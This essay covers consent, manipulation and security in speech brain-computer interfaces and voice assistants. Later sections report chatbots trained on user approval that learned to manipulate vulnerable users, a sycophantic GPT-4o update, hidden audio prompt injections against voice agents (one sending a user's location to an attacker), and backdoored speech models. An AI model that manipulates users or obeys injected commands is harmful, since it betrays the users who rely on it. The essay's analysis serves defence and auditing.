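Noland Arbaugh, the first person to receive Neuralink's implant, had been paralysed from the neck down for eight years and used a computer by tapping the screen with a stick held in his mouth. Vance's *The Merge* quotes him on how he saw his role in his family: "I just draw in resources and give nothing out." His only worry about the surgery was how much it would hurt his mother if something went wrong. He wanted to play video games again, help other people and become a cyborg, and he took the first device knowing that later ones would be better.

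Desperation alone doesn't make such a choice involuntary. Arbaugh already had poor options, and Neuralink added one without taking any away. If poor options ruled out consent, nobody with a serious illness could consent to treatment. But hope may lead people in his position to misunderstand a trial's purpose. Since the 1980s, researchers have documented a *therapeutic misconception*, in which participants believe that a trial exists to treat them. Early trials, including Neuralink's speech trial, mainly test safety.

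Such participants also depend on the company for information that nobody else has. Within weeks of Arbaugh's operation, most of the implant's threads had pulled out of his brain, and he lost much of his control of the cursor until engineers changed the software. Reuters reported in May 2024 that Neuralink had known from animal tests that the threads might retract. A company that has seen a risk in animals should tell participants about it before they consent, even if engineers can later work around it.

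Consent is at greater risk of being involuntary after the operation than before it. Suppose a woman has used a speech BCI for two years and has kept her job because of it, and the company then asks to use her recordings for a new product. If refusing means losing the device, she can't freely refuse, because she would lose her ability to speak. Before the surgery, she could have refused without losing anything. The remedy is to separate access to the device from permission to use her data, so that she keeps her voice whatever she decides.

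### Consenting through the device under test

A trial team also needs to know that a participant still consents, and she may answer through the decoder being tested. If the decoder drops the "not" from "I do not want to continue", it reverses her answer, but the word error rate for that sentence would be only one in six.

In 2017 a team led from Tübingen reported that four people with ALS, who could no longer move even their eyes, had answered yes-or-no questions with about 70% accuracy through sensors measuring blood flow in the brain. One man's family asked him whether his daughter should marry her boyfriend, and the system returned "no" nine times out of ten. The journal retracted the paper in 2019, after Germany's main research funder found misconduct in the work.

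Even a true accuracy of 70% would be far too low to establish consent. If the errors are independent, taking the majority of three answers raises the accuracy to 78%, and the majority of nine raises it to 90%. Repetition doesn't correct a decoder's bias towards "yes", so the questioner should also ask the reverse question ("Do you want to stop?") and accept the answer only if the two answers are consistent.

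A better check is to ask through a channel that doesn't use the decoder. T15 has a head-controlled mouse and an interpreter, and T17 can still move his eyes. Before a Tübingen team implanted electrodes in another man with ALS, it sought his consent while he could still answer with eye movements, and his family agreed too. When a disease will take away the last independent channel, the team should ask early about later decisions, including when the person would want the device turned off.

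ALS impairs thinking to some extent in up to half of patients, and roughly one in seven develops a dementia that affects judgement. A team should therefore test participants' capacity to consent and repeat the test over a long trial. But being unable to speak isn't evidence that someone can't decide, and a slow or garbled answer may be caused by the decoder.

### When the trial or the company ends

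Implant companies have failed their users in opposite ways, by taking a device out and by leaving it in without support.

Rita Leggett, an Australian with severe epilepsy, received an implant from NeuroVista that warned her of seizures. She came to feel that it was part of her. When the company ran out of money, the trial team advised participants to have their devices removed. Leggett and her husband tried to buy hers, but she eventually gave in and had it removed. MIT Technology Review reported in 2023 that she still grieved for it. She had agreed to join a trial that would eventually end, but she couldn't have known beforehand how she would feel about losing the implant, because having it changed her.

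The California company Second Sight made the Argus II, an implant that stimulates the retina to give blind people a crude form of vision. More than 350 people received it. The company stopped making it in 2019 and nearly collapsed the next year. IEEE Spectrum found in 2022 that users had lost access to repairs and upgrades, and some didn't know whom to ask. Another company, Autonomic Technologies, failed in 2019 and left more than 700 people with a stimulator for cluster headaches and no support. One of them, an engineer, has kept his working by repairing it himself.

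None of these was a speech BCI, but speech BCIs need more upkeep because the decoder has to be recalibrated as the signal drifts. If the company that made her device closed, a user would gradually lose the ability to speak through it, even if the electrodes still worked. Removing the hardware takes more surgery, and a stent like Synchron's becomes embedded in the wall of the blood vessel. So a participant can usually withdraw from recording at once but may never be able to have the implant removed.

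The Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's code for research on people, calls for arrangements for participants' care after a trial, and for researchers to explain these arrangements as part of consent. A useful explanation would cover who pays for maintenance and removal, for how long, and whether the money is set aside where creditors can't reach it. Publishing the device's technical documents would also help, since another engineer could then maintain it. Companies may object that such commitments make small trials unaffordable. If so, participants are bearing the cost without having agreed to it, and researchers should at least tell them this in the consent form.

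### New purposes

Brain recordings from a few paralysed volunteers are scarce and useful to many people. The Stanford and Davis groups have published some of theirs so that others can build better decoders, and the Davis recordings became the basis of a public programming contest. Publication speeds up research that may help people like the volunteers, but it makes withdrawal impossible in practice because nobody can recall the copies. Companies have also begun to train general models on brain recordings. In 2025 Synchron announced Chiral, a "foundation model" that learns from recordings across many people and tasks. Someone who agreed to let engineers tune her own decoder has not agreed to help train a commercial model for others, though she might well say yes if asked.

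Buyers of consumer headbands have no ethics committee to ask such questions for them. In 2024 the Neurorights Foundation, a campaign group that Yuste helped to found, reviewed the policies of 30 companies that sell brain-sensing products. Only one restricted its own access to customers' neural data. Nearly two-thirds could share data with third parties in some circumstances, and two implied that they already sold it. In April 2025 three US senators cited the review when they asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate the industry. The review shows what buyers were agreeing to let companies do at the time, not what the companies did, and some of the policies have probably been rewritten since.

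### Agreeing to what nobody can foresee

One argument holds that better forms or settings can't make consent valid. A person has to know roughly what she is agreeing to, but neither she nor the company knows what people will later be able to infer from her recording. A woman who wears a sleep headband in 2026 can't consent to a test for Parkinson's disease that somebody invents in 2031 and runs on her old recordings. Helen Nissenbaum and Solon Barocas add that refusing might not protect her either. If enough other people share their recordings, a company can learn the pattern from them and apply it to anyone whose signal it obtains.

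People often validly agree to open-ended uses. Biobank donors, for example, let researchers use their blood for studies that nobody has designed yet, and hardly anyone thinks their consent invalid. But a biobank usually has a committee that reviews each new study, and donors can withdraw, so they can trust the process without having to predict its results. A company that may change its terms when it likes offers nothing comparable. A single permission for everything that might later be learned from a recording is therefore not valid consent. Consent to a named use can still be valid, but a new use would need either a new request or some other protection.

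*Layered permissions* ask for separate consent to decode a user's speech, keep the recordings, let people review them, train shared models, and look for signs of illness. This makes refusal easier, because a user can turn down one use and keep the rest. But each extra question makes people more likely to say yes by reflex, so the number of layers has to stay small, and the sensitive ones should be off by default.

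*Default deletion* protects most directly against unforeseeable uses, because nobody can run a test developed in 2031 on a recording that no longer exists. But it destroys recordings that might have improved the decoder or revealed a disease in time to treat it. Deletion also leaves models already trained on the data unchanged, as Amazon's exception illustrates.

*Fiduciary duties* would require a company to act in its users' interests, as a doctor or lawyer must. The legal scholar Jack Balkin proposed this for companies that hold personal data. Such a duty would cover uses that nobody foresaw and protect people who never read the terms. Lina Khan and David Pozen object that a company's directors already owe loyalty to its shareholders, and that a company that makes its money by exploiting data can't serve both shareholders and users. Their objection is serious for advertising companies,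 but weaker for an implant maker whose users pay for a working voice, as long as the company doesn't also sell data.

*Outright limits* forbid a use even when people consent to it. They take a choice away from people who would have agreed, which is a loss when the use is harmless. They make the most sense where people can't realistically refuse, as when an employer asks staff to wear a brain-recording headband, and where one person's consent exposes others. Bystanders need these limits most, because the other remedies work only for users with accounts.

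### Ways to say stop

Withdrawal depends on what a particular control stops, and on who can reach it:

| Control | Who can use it | What it stops | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Echo's microphone button | Anyone who can reach it | All listening, by cutting power to the microphones | Earlier recordings |
| Google's Guest Mode | Almost anyone who speaks to the device | Saving to the owner's account | Google still processes the request, and other apps may keep it |
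| Siri Recap's schedule | The wearer | Listening at chosen times and places | Everyone nearby at other times |
| A decoder trained to ignore inner speech | Built in | Output from inner speech | Inner speech in the raw recording |

The Echo's button is the most trustworthy because it works on the hardware and shows a red light that a guest can check. Guest Mode is easier for a visitor, who can turn it on by voice, but the host can turn it off the same way.

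A paralysed user can't press a mute button, and if a carer presses it for her, the carer controls when she can speak. If she mutes the implant with a decoded command, the decoder has to keep running to detect the command that unmutes it. An eye-operated switch avoids both problems for people who can control their gaze. T15, for example, uses his to rate his sentences. The switch should stop the system storing data as well as producing output, and show everyone in the room that both have stopped.

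Separate permissions for decoding attempted and inner speech are technically plausible, since there is evidence that a decoder can learn to ignore imagined sentences. Khajehnejad and colleagues want evaluators to test safeguards against unintended decoding as well as accuracy. Separate permissions would need such a test because users can't check what the software ignored. If a BCI runs on inner speech, the mental keyword would have to separate what the user wants decoded from what she doesn't, and it would do so less reliably.

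Neither safeguard changes what the device records. If the company keeps the raw signal, a later decoder could extract the inner speech that today's decoder ignores, even though the user refused to have it decoded. Permission to decode only attempted speech should therefore come with a limit on how long the company keeps the raw signal. Engineers need some of it, because T15's decoder recalibrates itself on sentences he has marked correct. That justifies keeping the signal from those sentences for as long as recalibration needs it, but not the signal from the hours between them, when he wasn't trying to say anything.

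## Manipulation through a voice or a brain interface

Consent to a recording doesn't settle how a company may use it to influence the person recorded. A smart speaker that detected that its owner was tired might suggest an early night, or it might choose that moment to offer her a subscription. Both would influence her, but most people would object only to the subscription offer.

### What counts as manipulation

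Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. An influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily discover it by asking themselves why they made the choice. The weaknesses include biases that nearly everyone has, such as going along with the crowd, and personal vulnerabilities, such as a particular fear or a shortage of money.

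Suppose a customer phones to cancel a subscription. The company's voice agent could influence her in several ways:

| Influence | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| Persuasion | Points out that she used the service 20 times last month, which she can check and weigh |
| Coercion | Tells her that cancelling will also delete her family photos, which leaves her no reasonable choice |
| Deception | Claims falsely that the price is about to double for anyone who rejoins |
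| Manipulation without a lie | Switches to a hurt tone because her records show that she gives in to guilt |
| Ordinary design | Speaks clearly and reads out the commonest option first |

Persuasion and coercion are open, since the person being influenced knows what the other party is trying to do. Susser and colleagues count deception as one kind of manipulation. Design is harder to classify, because every menu has some order and the order affects what people pick. They ask whether a design's influence is hidden, and whether it exploits a weakness or corrects one. A nutrition label is open and helps people think. A cafeteria that puts healthy food at eye level relies on people not noticing, so Susser and colleagues consider it plausibly manipulative, though the benefit may still justify it.

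Some philosophers instead define manipulation as influence that bypasses reasoning, whether or not the person notices. On that view, an open guilt trip is manipulative too. Susser and colleagues reply that people who know about an influence can allow for it. This reply is convincing for a salesman's flattery but less so for a voice, because listeners can hear a tone without knowing how it affects them. The customer in the example can hear that the agent sounds hurt, but she cannot know that the company chose that tone for her.

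The word "intentionally" is hard to apply when software learns its own tactics. Perhaps nobody decided that the agent should sound hurt, and training rewarded it for keeping customers. It seems fair to call this manipulation by the company if the company chose the goal and kept rewarding the tactic after it could have found out about it.

Susser and colleagues think the deepest harm of manipulation is to autonomy. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply in the journal that published their paper, argues that showing a loss of autonomy takes empirical testing. For example, a voice interface that sounds hurt might persuade a customer to subscribe for another month without making her any less able to run her own life.

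### Soothing, upbeat and well timed

A soothing voice that reads out breathing exercises isn't manipulative. The listener can hear that it is soothing, and she probably chose the app because she wanted to calm down. The same voice would be manipulative if a company used it to answer complaints because it had learned from its data that calm callers forget to ask for refunds.

An upbeat sales voice is closer to the border with manipulation, but most people recognise one and allow for it. *The Manipulative Power of Voice Characteristics* (2025) tested synthetic female voices in Mandarin and found no style that worked in every situation. Friendly voices worked well in many situations but were particularly bad at persuading people who had asked a question. Exaggerated emotion put listeners off, especially when shopping. "When it is too exaggerated, it just feels fake," one participant said. A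 mildly friendly voice is therefore more likely to influence people unnoticed than an obvious sales pitch.

An assistant that waits until a user sounds tired to offer her something meets every part of the definition of manipulation. She can see the offer, but she doesn't know why it came at ten at night, and the assistant is exploiting a moment when she is less likely to think it over. If it detected her tiredness and suggested leaving a large purchase until morning, it would be protecting her from that weakness.

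A useful test for manipulation is whether the influence would still work if the system explained it honestly. A voice assistant can tell a user, "You sound tired, so perhaps decide tomorrow," and the advice still works. If the assistant chose that moment to sell something because the user sounded tired, admitting this would end the sale.

### Does speech persuade better than writing?

Written conversations with AI can change people's minds. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), a conversation with GPT-4o moved British adults 41% further towards the AI's position than reading a single AI-written message did, and a conversation with GPT-4.5 moved them 52% further. Between 36 and 42% of the effect of GPT-4o's conversations remained a month later. AI also beat expert human persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), which covered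 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

The few direct comparisons don't show that a human-sounding voice makes an AI more persuasive. In *Future You* (2025), people talked to an AI version of their older selves, and trust and persuasion did not differ significantly between text, voice and an animated avatar. The analysis covered only about 92 people in four groups, so it would have reliably detected only a large difference, of roughly 0.8 standard deviations. Marketing experiments that compare spoken and written agents have given mixed results, perhaps because the quality of synthetic speech varies.

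Other studies show that spoken AI can persuade, but they don't show whether it persuades better than text. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026), AI persuaded people more than a control conversation did, both in writing and in speech. The spoken group had only 24 people, and they could read a transcript as they talked.

Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026), in *The AI's Poker Face*, ran a much larger spoken experiment with 616 British adults. Most of them talked with GPT-4o for about ten minutes about whether feminism has gone too far or not far enough, while a control group only recorded its own views. The researchers told one version of the model to hold that feminism has not gone far enough and another to hold that it has gone too far. They gave a third version no position, and told none of them to persuade. Compared with the control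 group, opinions on an 11-point scale moved as follows:

- by 0.96 points towards "not far enough" with the version that held this view
- by 0.38 points towards "too far" with the version that held the opposite view
- by 0.37 points towards "not far enough" with the version that had no assigned position.

The experiment had no written version, covered one topic and measured opinions immediately after the conversation. The model has since been retired. But the result for the third version is useful for the definition because the voice influenced people in a direction that nobody had chosen for that conversation, which Susser and colleagues would not call manipulation.

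Participants rated the three versions as about equally persuasive, although the versions had moved opinions by different amounts, so people may be poor judges of how much a voice has influenced them. The model also flattered users or avoided really challenging them in at least 87% of conversations with each version. Users enjoyed those conversations more and felt that the model agreed with them, but their opinions moved no further. Similarly, *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) found that neither a warm manner nor answers tailored to the user's situation significantly changed trust.

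Hiding the persuasion doesn't seem to help much. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), a chatbot worked arguments about universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, into people's ordinary conversations for eight weeks, with little effect. In a separate experiment with 1,406 people, a single open conversation on the subject moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations. The research tested whether hiding an argument works, which is different from exploiting someone's mood.

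None of these experiments tested a voice that detects the user's feelings and adapts to them, so they don't show that adapting to emotion increases influence. The nearest evidence comes from *The Bots of Persuasion* (2026), in which a chatbot's pessimistic wording could put people in a worse mood, and this made them more likely to comply. But that chatbot wasn't reacting to feelings it had detected. An adaptive voice would also have to rely on emotion recognition, which is still unreliable for natural speech.

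### Four weeks of talking or typing

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the main long trial comparing spoken with written AI, run jointly by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. The researchers randomly assigned people to type to ChatGPT, to talk to a neutral, professional voice, or to talk to an engaging voice with more expressive speech and wording, for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. The results cover 981 of the 2,539 people enrolled. The researchers lost or excluded the rest, often for missed daily tasks or surveys, so the results describe the more persistent users.

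At the same amount of daily use, people who talked to the chatbot ended the month less lonely and less emotionally dependent on it than people who typed, and dependence was lowest with the engaging voice. The differences were very small, with regression coefficients of 0.03 to 0.04 for loneliness, on a scale from 1 to 4, and 0.07 to 0.11 for dependence, on a scale from 1 to 5.

Comparing people at the same amount of use leaves out any harm a voice might do by getting them to use it for longer, though. Participants spent 4.35 minutes a day typing, 5.56 minutes with the neutral voice and 6.16 minutes with the engaging one. Longer use went with more loneliness, less contact with other people and more dependence. However, the researchers did not assign anyone to heavy use, and lonely people may have talked for longer.

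The voices' advantage also faded among heavy users. Heavy users of the neutral voice saw less of other people and used the chatbot more compulsively than heavy users who typed. Loneliness fell a little on average during the month, but every group had a chatbot, so the season or the holidays might explain the fall.

People also shared more problems and sought support more often when typing than when speaking. Fang and colleagues suggest this may be because typing is more private when others are within earshot. People talked about their feelings about as much with the engaging voice as with the neutral one. The engaging voice ignored users' boundaries, for instance by failing to notice that someone was uncomfortable, in 14% of its messages, compared with 3% in text. Fang and colleagues think voice conversations may cut people off before they have finished.

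Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026, *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*) later used the same trial to study whom participants would choose to talk to about personal matters. Participants could choose both AI and a human. Over the four weeks, the share who would choose AI rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, and the share who would choose a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. The shift came from participants who had talked about personal subjects or whatever they liked, while those who had discussed impersonal subjects hardly changed.

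In two experiments, Shi and colleagues randomly assigned people to a five-minute written chat with either an AI or a stranger about an emotional experience. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who chatted with the AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who chatted with the stranger. The researchers did not check whom participants turned to later.

This kind of shift can happen without manipulation. People who found a chatbot helpful wanted to use it again, as they might return to a good café. A company would be manipulating users if it secretly identified the loneliest ones and tuned the chatbot to keep them from looking elsewhere.

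### What brain stimulation can change

A device that can read from the brain can't necessarily write to it. Most speech BCIs only record, so they can't directly create a mood or a wish. They can influence the user only through what she sees and hears, as a phone does.

The best evidence on writing to the brain comes from deep brain stimulation, in which implanted electrodes send electrical pulses to deep brain structures, most often to treat Parkinson's disease. *Qualitative studies involving users of clinical neurotechnology* reviews 36 papers based largely on patients' own accounts. Some patients acted more boldly and had more energy as their symptoms improved. Others became excessively talkative, reached a state "bordering on mania", or shopped compulsively, which one patient later called "ridiculous".

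*The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces* describes an extreme case. Brain stimulation left a 62-year-old Dutch man with Parkinson's disease in a permanent manic state that drugs could not control, and his doctors judged him unable to give informed consent while the device was on. With the device off, he could decide for himself but was severely disabled by the disease. In that state, he chose to have it turned on and to live in a psychiatric hospital.

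*Complications and Ethical Challenges in Neurosurgery for Psychiatric Disorders* describes personality changes as unusual and typically mild, temporary and manageable, but small surveys can make them look common. In *Personality Trait Changes After Device-Aided Therapy*, 12 of 17 patients with deep brain stimulation said they had become less extraverted, and 11 said they had become less conscientious. But 10 of 15 patients with a drug pump also reported becoming less conscientious, so the disease may explain part of the change. All the patients judged their earlier personalities from memory.

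Stimulation can make someone more energetic, impulsive or cheerful, and these broad changes can affect what she buys or agrees to. None of these patients' accounts describes anybody using stimulation to steer a person towards a particular belief, vote or product.

Methods that need no surgery are weaker still, so a headband that secretly changes its wearer's choices is a distant prospect. Transcranial magnetic stimulation sends strong magnetic pulses into the brain from a coil held against the head. Clinics use it to treat depression, usually in daily sessions over several weeks, and nobody could receive it without noticing. Headsets that pass a weak current through the scalp are easier to wear, but when Vöröslakos and colleagues measured the current in human cadavers in 2018, skin and skull kept out about three-quarters of it. The headsets' effects on mood and decisions have been small and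 inconsistent. Focused ultrasound can reach deeper, but it is still experimental.

Suggested words are a more immediate risk for people with implants. In *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues*, Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2026) found that people who wrote with a biased assistant moved towards its opinions, mostly without realising it. Implant users have more reason to accept suggestions, so they would be more exposed to this influence, especially when one person controls both the implant and the chatbot, as Musk does.

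### The closed-loop argument

A *closed loop* is a system that reads the person's state, acts on the person, and reads the effect. The worry that such a system would become manipulative rests on four steps:

1. The system reads something about the user's state, such as tiredness or loneliness.
2. It learns which of its outputs change that state, or change what she does next.
3. Its training rewards it for a goal that isn't hers, such as sales or time spent.
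4. It therefore learns to exploit her weak moments, even if nobody told it to.

An invented example shows why the last step would follow from the others. Suppose a user accepts 1% of subscription offers when she is rested and 3% when she is tired, and she is tired on 30% of evenings. Offers made on random evenings succeed 1.6% of the time. Suppose the company also has a detector that is right 70% of the time, whether she is tired or rested. When it signals tiredness, she is tired half the time, so offers made then succeed 2% of the time. The company gets 25% more sales per offer, even though the detector is too unreliable to judge one person on one evening.

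Both kinds of interface can **read a user's state** to some degree. Software can detect some signs of stress, illness or emotion in a voice, but not reliably, and headbands that record brain activity can detect sleepiness. Some medical implants respond to such readings automatically. In February 2025 the FDA approved Medtronic's adaptive stimulator for Parkinson's disease, which measures brain activity linked to symptoms and adjusts the current in response.

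**Learning what changes the state** has gone furthest in medicine. In 2021 Scangos and colleagues at the University of California, San Francisco, treated a woman with severe depression that other treatments had not relieved. Over several days they found a pattern of brain activity that accompanied her symptoms and a place in the brain where stimulation relieved them. They then programmed an implant with a fixed rule, to stimulate that place whenever it detected the pattern, and she recovered within months. For chatbots, the evidence is correlational. In the four-week trial, participants whose chatbot validated their feelings more often were more likely to prefer AI afterwards. A company with millions of conversations could find patterns like this and test them on its users.

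**Rewarding a model for influencing people** makes it more persuasive in written conversation. In the *Levers* experiments, researchers trained a reward model, which scores possible replies, to pick the most persuasive ones. According to the University of Oxford (2025), this kind of training can make small, widely available models as persuasive as huge proprietary ones. Companies have also considered using signs of a user's health or mood commercially. In 2018 Amazon received a patent for a voice assistant that could notice a cough or a low mood and offer a suitable product, though a patent doesn't show that the company built it. In the brain studies, by contrast, doctors chose a goal that the patient shared.

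In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots to win approval from simulated users. Even when only 2% of those users were easy to manipulate, the chatbots learned to identify and manipulate them while treating the others normally. In a milder case in a real product, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in April 2025 that flattered users and encouraged their doubts and anger. OpenAI said that a new training signal based on users' ratings had probably contributed.

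Evidence is lacking on whether voice assistants are better at influencing real users when they can detect their moods. Brain implants have detected and changed mood in at least one patient, but to use this commercially, a company would have to put stimulating electrodes into its customers' brains.

### What would protect people

Disclosure is the simplest protection. *Disclosure By Design* (2026) found that models admit to being AI at different rates in text and in speech, so a company that tests only typed conversations can't be sure what its telephone agent will tell a caller. But knowing that the speaker is an AI doesn't remove its influence. People in the open conversations about basic income knew they were talking to an AI, and their views still shifted. Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some participants that the writing assistant was biased, but the warning did not reduce the assistant's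 effect. Disclosure probably works better when it explains a tactic as it is being used, for example by telling the user that an offer is an advertisement and why she is getting it now.

**Limits on emotion sensing** would stop a company from labelling its customers as sad or tired, but not from using a system that learns directly from sound which callers buy, because that system never has to name an emotion. Sensing also has good uses. In the four-week trial, the neutral voice failed to offer support in 12.6% of its messages, compared with 8.3% for the engaging one, and a voice that ignored distress entirely could do worse. A better rule would let an assistant use a person's tone to decide how to answer her, but not when to sell to her or what to offer.

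**Separating assistance from advertising** removes the reward that the closed-loop argument depends on. In early 2026 OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT, promising to label them, keep them apart from the answers and not let them affect what the model writes. An advertisement can appear in its own box on a screen, but in a spoken conversation it would need a different voice or an announcement, as on the radio. The separation also has to cover training, since an assistant rewarded for keeping people talking has a commercial goal even if it never mentions a product. For an implant that a person needs in order to speak, the safest rule is no advertising, because they can't switch to a competitor without surgery.

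**Independent testing** is necessary because neither users nor outsiders can easily see the effect. To tell a 2% success rate from a 1.6% one, a researcher would need about 17,000 offers of each kind. A company with millions of customers can collect that many quickly, but an outside researcher cannot. The timing of offers is much easier to test. An auditor could play the same request thousands of times in a rested voice and a tired one and count the offers that follow each. The auditor would need access to the product with its commercial settings switched on, and preferably to records of what the training rewarded.

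Auditors could use simulated listeners to test longer conversations. The simulator in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability* updates a listener's beliefs after each message. The accuracy of such tests depends on how closely the simulation matches real people.

Auditors should measure what people do as well as what they think. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), conversations with AI raised the share of people who signed real petitions by more than ten percentage points. The versions that changed attitudes most were not the ones that changed behaviour most, and the two effects were uncorrelated. An assistant could therefore show little effect on opinions in a test and still be very good at getting people to sign petitions or buy things.

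## Attacks on the interface and its data

Unlike a company that manipulates users through an interface it runs, an outside attacker has to get into the interface first. The attacker could then give commands as the user, change what the user appears to say, block the user from communicating, or take the user's recordings and the models trained on them. A defence against one of these attacks may not work against another. For example, encrypting a user's recordings doesn't stop a stranger from shouting an order to their smart speaker through the letterbox.

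### Commands from somebody else

Unlike a keyboard, a microphone can take input from anything within earshot. In April 2017 Burger King broadcast a television advertisement in which an actor said Google's wake word and asked what a Whopper was. Viewers' Google Home speakers read out the burger's Wikipedia entry until Google blocked the clip a few hours later. The advertiser had deliberately caused false activations without access to anyone's device.

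Between 2017 and 2019, security researchers showed that an attacker could hide voice commands from the people in the room. A team at Zhejiang University controlled Siri, Alexa and other assistants with sounds too high-pitched for people to hear. Other teams disguised commands within ordinary audio or sent them to the microphone by laser.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Piggybacking on Perception*, point out that such attacks had usually assumed a quiet room. They tested whether newer audio models, which can operate other programs, would follow a hidden instruction that played while the user was talking. Each test mixed an ordinary request with a malicious one that was disguised in one of ten ways, such as being spoken in a foreign language or made inaudible. They ran 11 models in a sandbox of simulated tools that sent no real payments or messages.

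The models followed the malicious instruction 49% of the time on average, ranging from 27% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 69% for Gemini 3 Pro. Flash-Lite's lower rate was probably due to a weaker ability to follow spoken instructions rather than greater caution, because it carried out only 42% of ordinary requests when there was no attack, compared with 93% for Gemini 3 Pro. Instructions disguised in a foreign language worked 72% of the time, and whispered ones 6%.

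Liu's team also attacked a real product, the Doubao AI Smartphone, while 20 volunteers asked it about the weather and a travel route. Inaudible commands succeeded about 60% of the time, and the volunteers rarely noticed them. In one demonstration, the phone sent the user's live location to the attacker by text message. The inaudible attacks needed laboratory equipment close to the phone, so they would be harder to carry out in the street.

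Wang, Kang and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Acoustic Sensing to Physical Actions*, a survey of voice agents, that these agents are vulnerable because recognising words correctly doesn't establish who spoke them or whether the speaker had the authority to give the order. If an agent remembers earlier conversations, a planted instruction can also stay in its memory and affect later requests.

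### Cloned voices and voice passwords

A device that obeys only its owner's voice is still vulnerable, because cloning software can imitate that voice. In March 2024 OpenAI said that its own cloning tool needed a 15-second sample, and it recommended that banks stop using voices to authenticate customers. A year earlier the journalist Joseph Cox used a clone of his own voice, together with his date of birth, to pass Lloyds Bank's telephone check and get into his account.

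The best-known frauds have deceived people, not software. In 2019, according to the company's insurer, the head of a British energy company sent €220,000 to criminals after a phone call in what sounded like his German boss's voice. The insurer blamed cloning software. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid out about $25 million after a video call with fake versions of the finance chief and other colleagues. Listeners can't reliably detect such fakes. Barrington, Cooper and Farid found in 2025 that people took a clone and the real person for the same speaker about 80% of the time, and recognised a cloned voice as artificial only about 60% of the time.

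A voice makes a poor password because people reveal it in every conversation and can't change it if it's stolen. Asking the caller to repeat a random phrase defeats a recording but not a voice clone that can say anything. A voice match is good enough for choosing whose playlist to start, but not for authorizing a bank transfer.

A bank that rejected all artificial speech would also reject people who speak through BCIs, such as T15, whose BCI uses a synthetic copy of his earlier voice. Anyone who stole the voice model could speak in the same voice.

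### Changing what the user appears to say

An attacker who can tamper with a speech recogniser can target one person without imitating anyone. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) describes speech models altered so that one chosen person's ordinary voice triggered false output, while everyone else got normal results. An engineer who tested the model with her own voice would find nothing wrong, and the victim might blame his accent or his microphone. Retraining on clean data removed the tampering. Disguising the speaker's voice made the attack less likely to work, but an attacker who planned for this could get around it. The attacker has to reach the model before the victim uses it, so the danger is greatest for companies that build on models from unvetted sources.

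*Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods* (Bagley, Rose and colleagues, 2026) describes a laboratory attack that sent false brain signals by radio to a real EEG headset, from about three metres away and through walls, and could completely override the wearer's own signals. *When Thoughts Go Digital* (Mathews and Kim, 2026) reports that the attack made a brain-controlled keyboard type "I HATE MIT" when the user intended "I LOVE MIT", and crashed a drone the user was steering.

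Attacks on the decoder itself have mostly used stored recordings. Tiny additions to an EEG signal could make a spelling program output any character the attacker chose. Attackers could also alter public EEG data so that a hidden trigger appears only after a developer adapts the decoder to a new user. Bagley and colleagues warn that engineers may miss slower sabotage, because BCI signals drift anyway and a failing decoder looks like one that needs recalibrating.

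For a speech implant, the computer beside the user is probably an easier target than the brain signal. Malicious software there could change a finished sentence without decoding any brain signals. T15 would see or hear the false sentence, but he and his visitors know that the decoder sometimes produces fluent mistakes, so they would have little reason to suspect an intruder.

### Blocking the channel

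Blocking a user's requests is easier than impersonating the user, because the attacker only has to cause enough interference. In tests by Liu and colleagues, the models normally carried out 76% of users' requests, but only 25% when a hidden instruction overlapped with them.

An attacker could do the same to an implant by draining its battery, a risk that *Advancing Brain-Computer Interface Closed-Loop Systems for Neurorehabilitation* describes. Bagley and colleagues also expect ransomware, in which criminals lock a device and demand payment to restore it. If a deep brain stimulator stopped, its user's tremors could return, and a speech BCI user could lose the ability to speak. These attacks are forecasts, but an attack aimed at something else could also disable a device. If a speech decoder runs on a company's server, any attack that takes the server down also silences the decoder's users.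 Decoders should therefore be able to run without a network connection.

### Taking recordings and models

In February 2026 the engineer Aimilios Hatzistamou found that he could read the brainwaves of strangers who used the same smart sleep mask as he did. *My smart sleep mask broadcasts users' brainwaves to an open MQTT broker* explains that every copy of the mask's app used the same login to the company's server, which gave him access to live data from about 25 devices. Some of these were air-quality monitors and room sensors, although Tom's Hardware's *Engineer finds his smart sleep mask can read other people's brainwaves* counted them all as masks. He captured a couple of minutes of EEG from two sleeping people. The masks can also stimulate the muscles around the eyes, and the same login would have let him trigger this on strangers. He reported the flaw to the company instead. An AI model,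 Claude Opus 4.6, did most of the technical work in half an hour, so finding such flaws now takes less expertise.

A second consumer product had a milder flaw. GCVE's *CVE-2026-2671* (2026), an entry in a public database of security flaws, records that a neurofeedback headset from Mendi sent sensitive data over Bluetooth without encryption. An attacker would have to be close by, and the entry lists no known exploitation. Mendi did not respond to the warning. These two cases suggest that some makers of consumer devices are not keeping pace with the technology, although Mathews and Kim, lawyers who advise technology companies, write that industry leaders are.

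In September 2025, Neon, an app that paid people for recordings of their phone calls, went offline after TechCrunch found that users could access one another's calls. Thieves could use such recordings to clone the speakers' voices, whereas stolen brain recordings are less useful until decoders improve. Bagley and colleagues want companies to adopt quantum-resistant encryption now, because thieves can store encrypted recordings until quantum computers are able to decrypt them.

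Attackers can also copy a decoder by querying it repeatedly and training their own model on its outputs. They could then study the copy for weaknesses without alerting the company. Some attackers try to reconstruct private data from a model's outputs, but Bagley and colleagues knew of no published demonstration of this on neural data.
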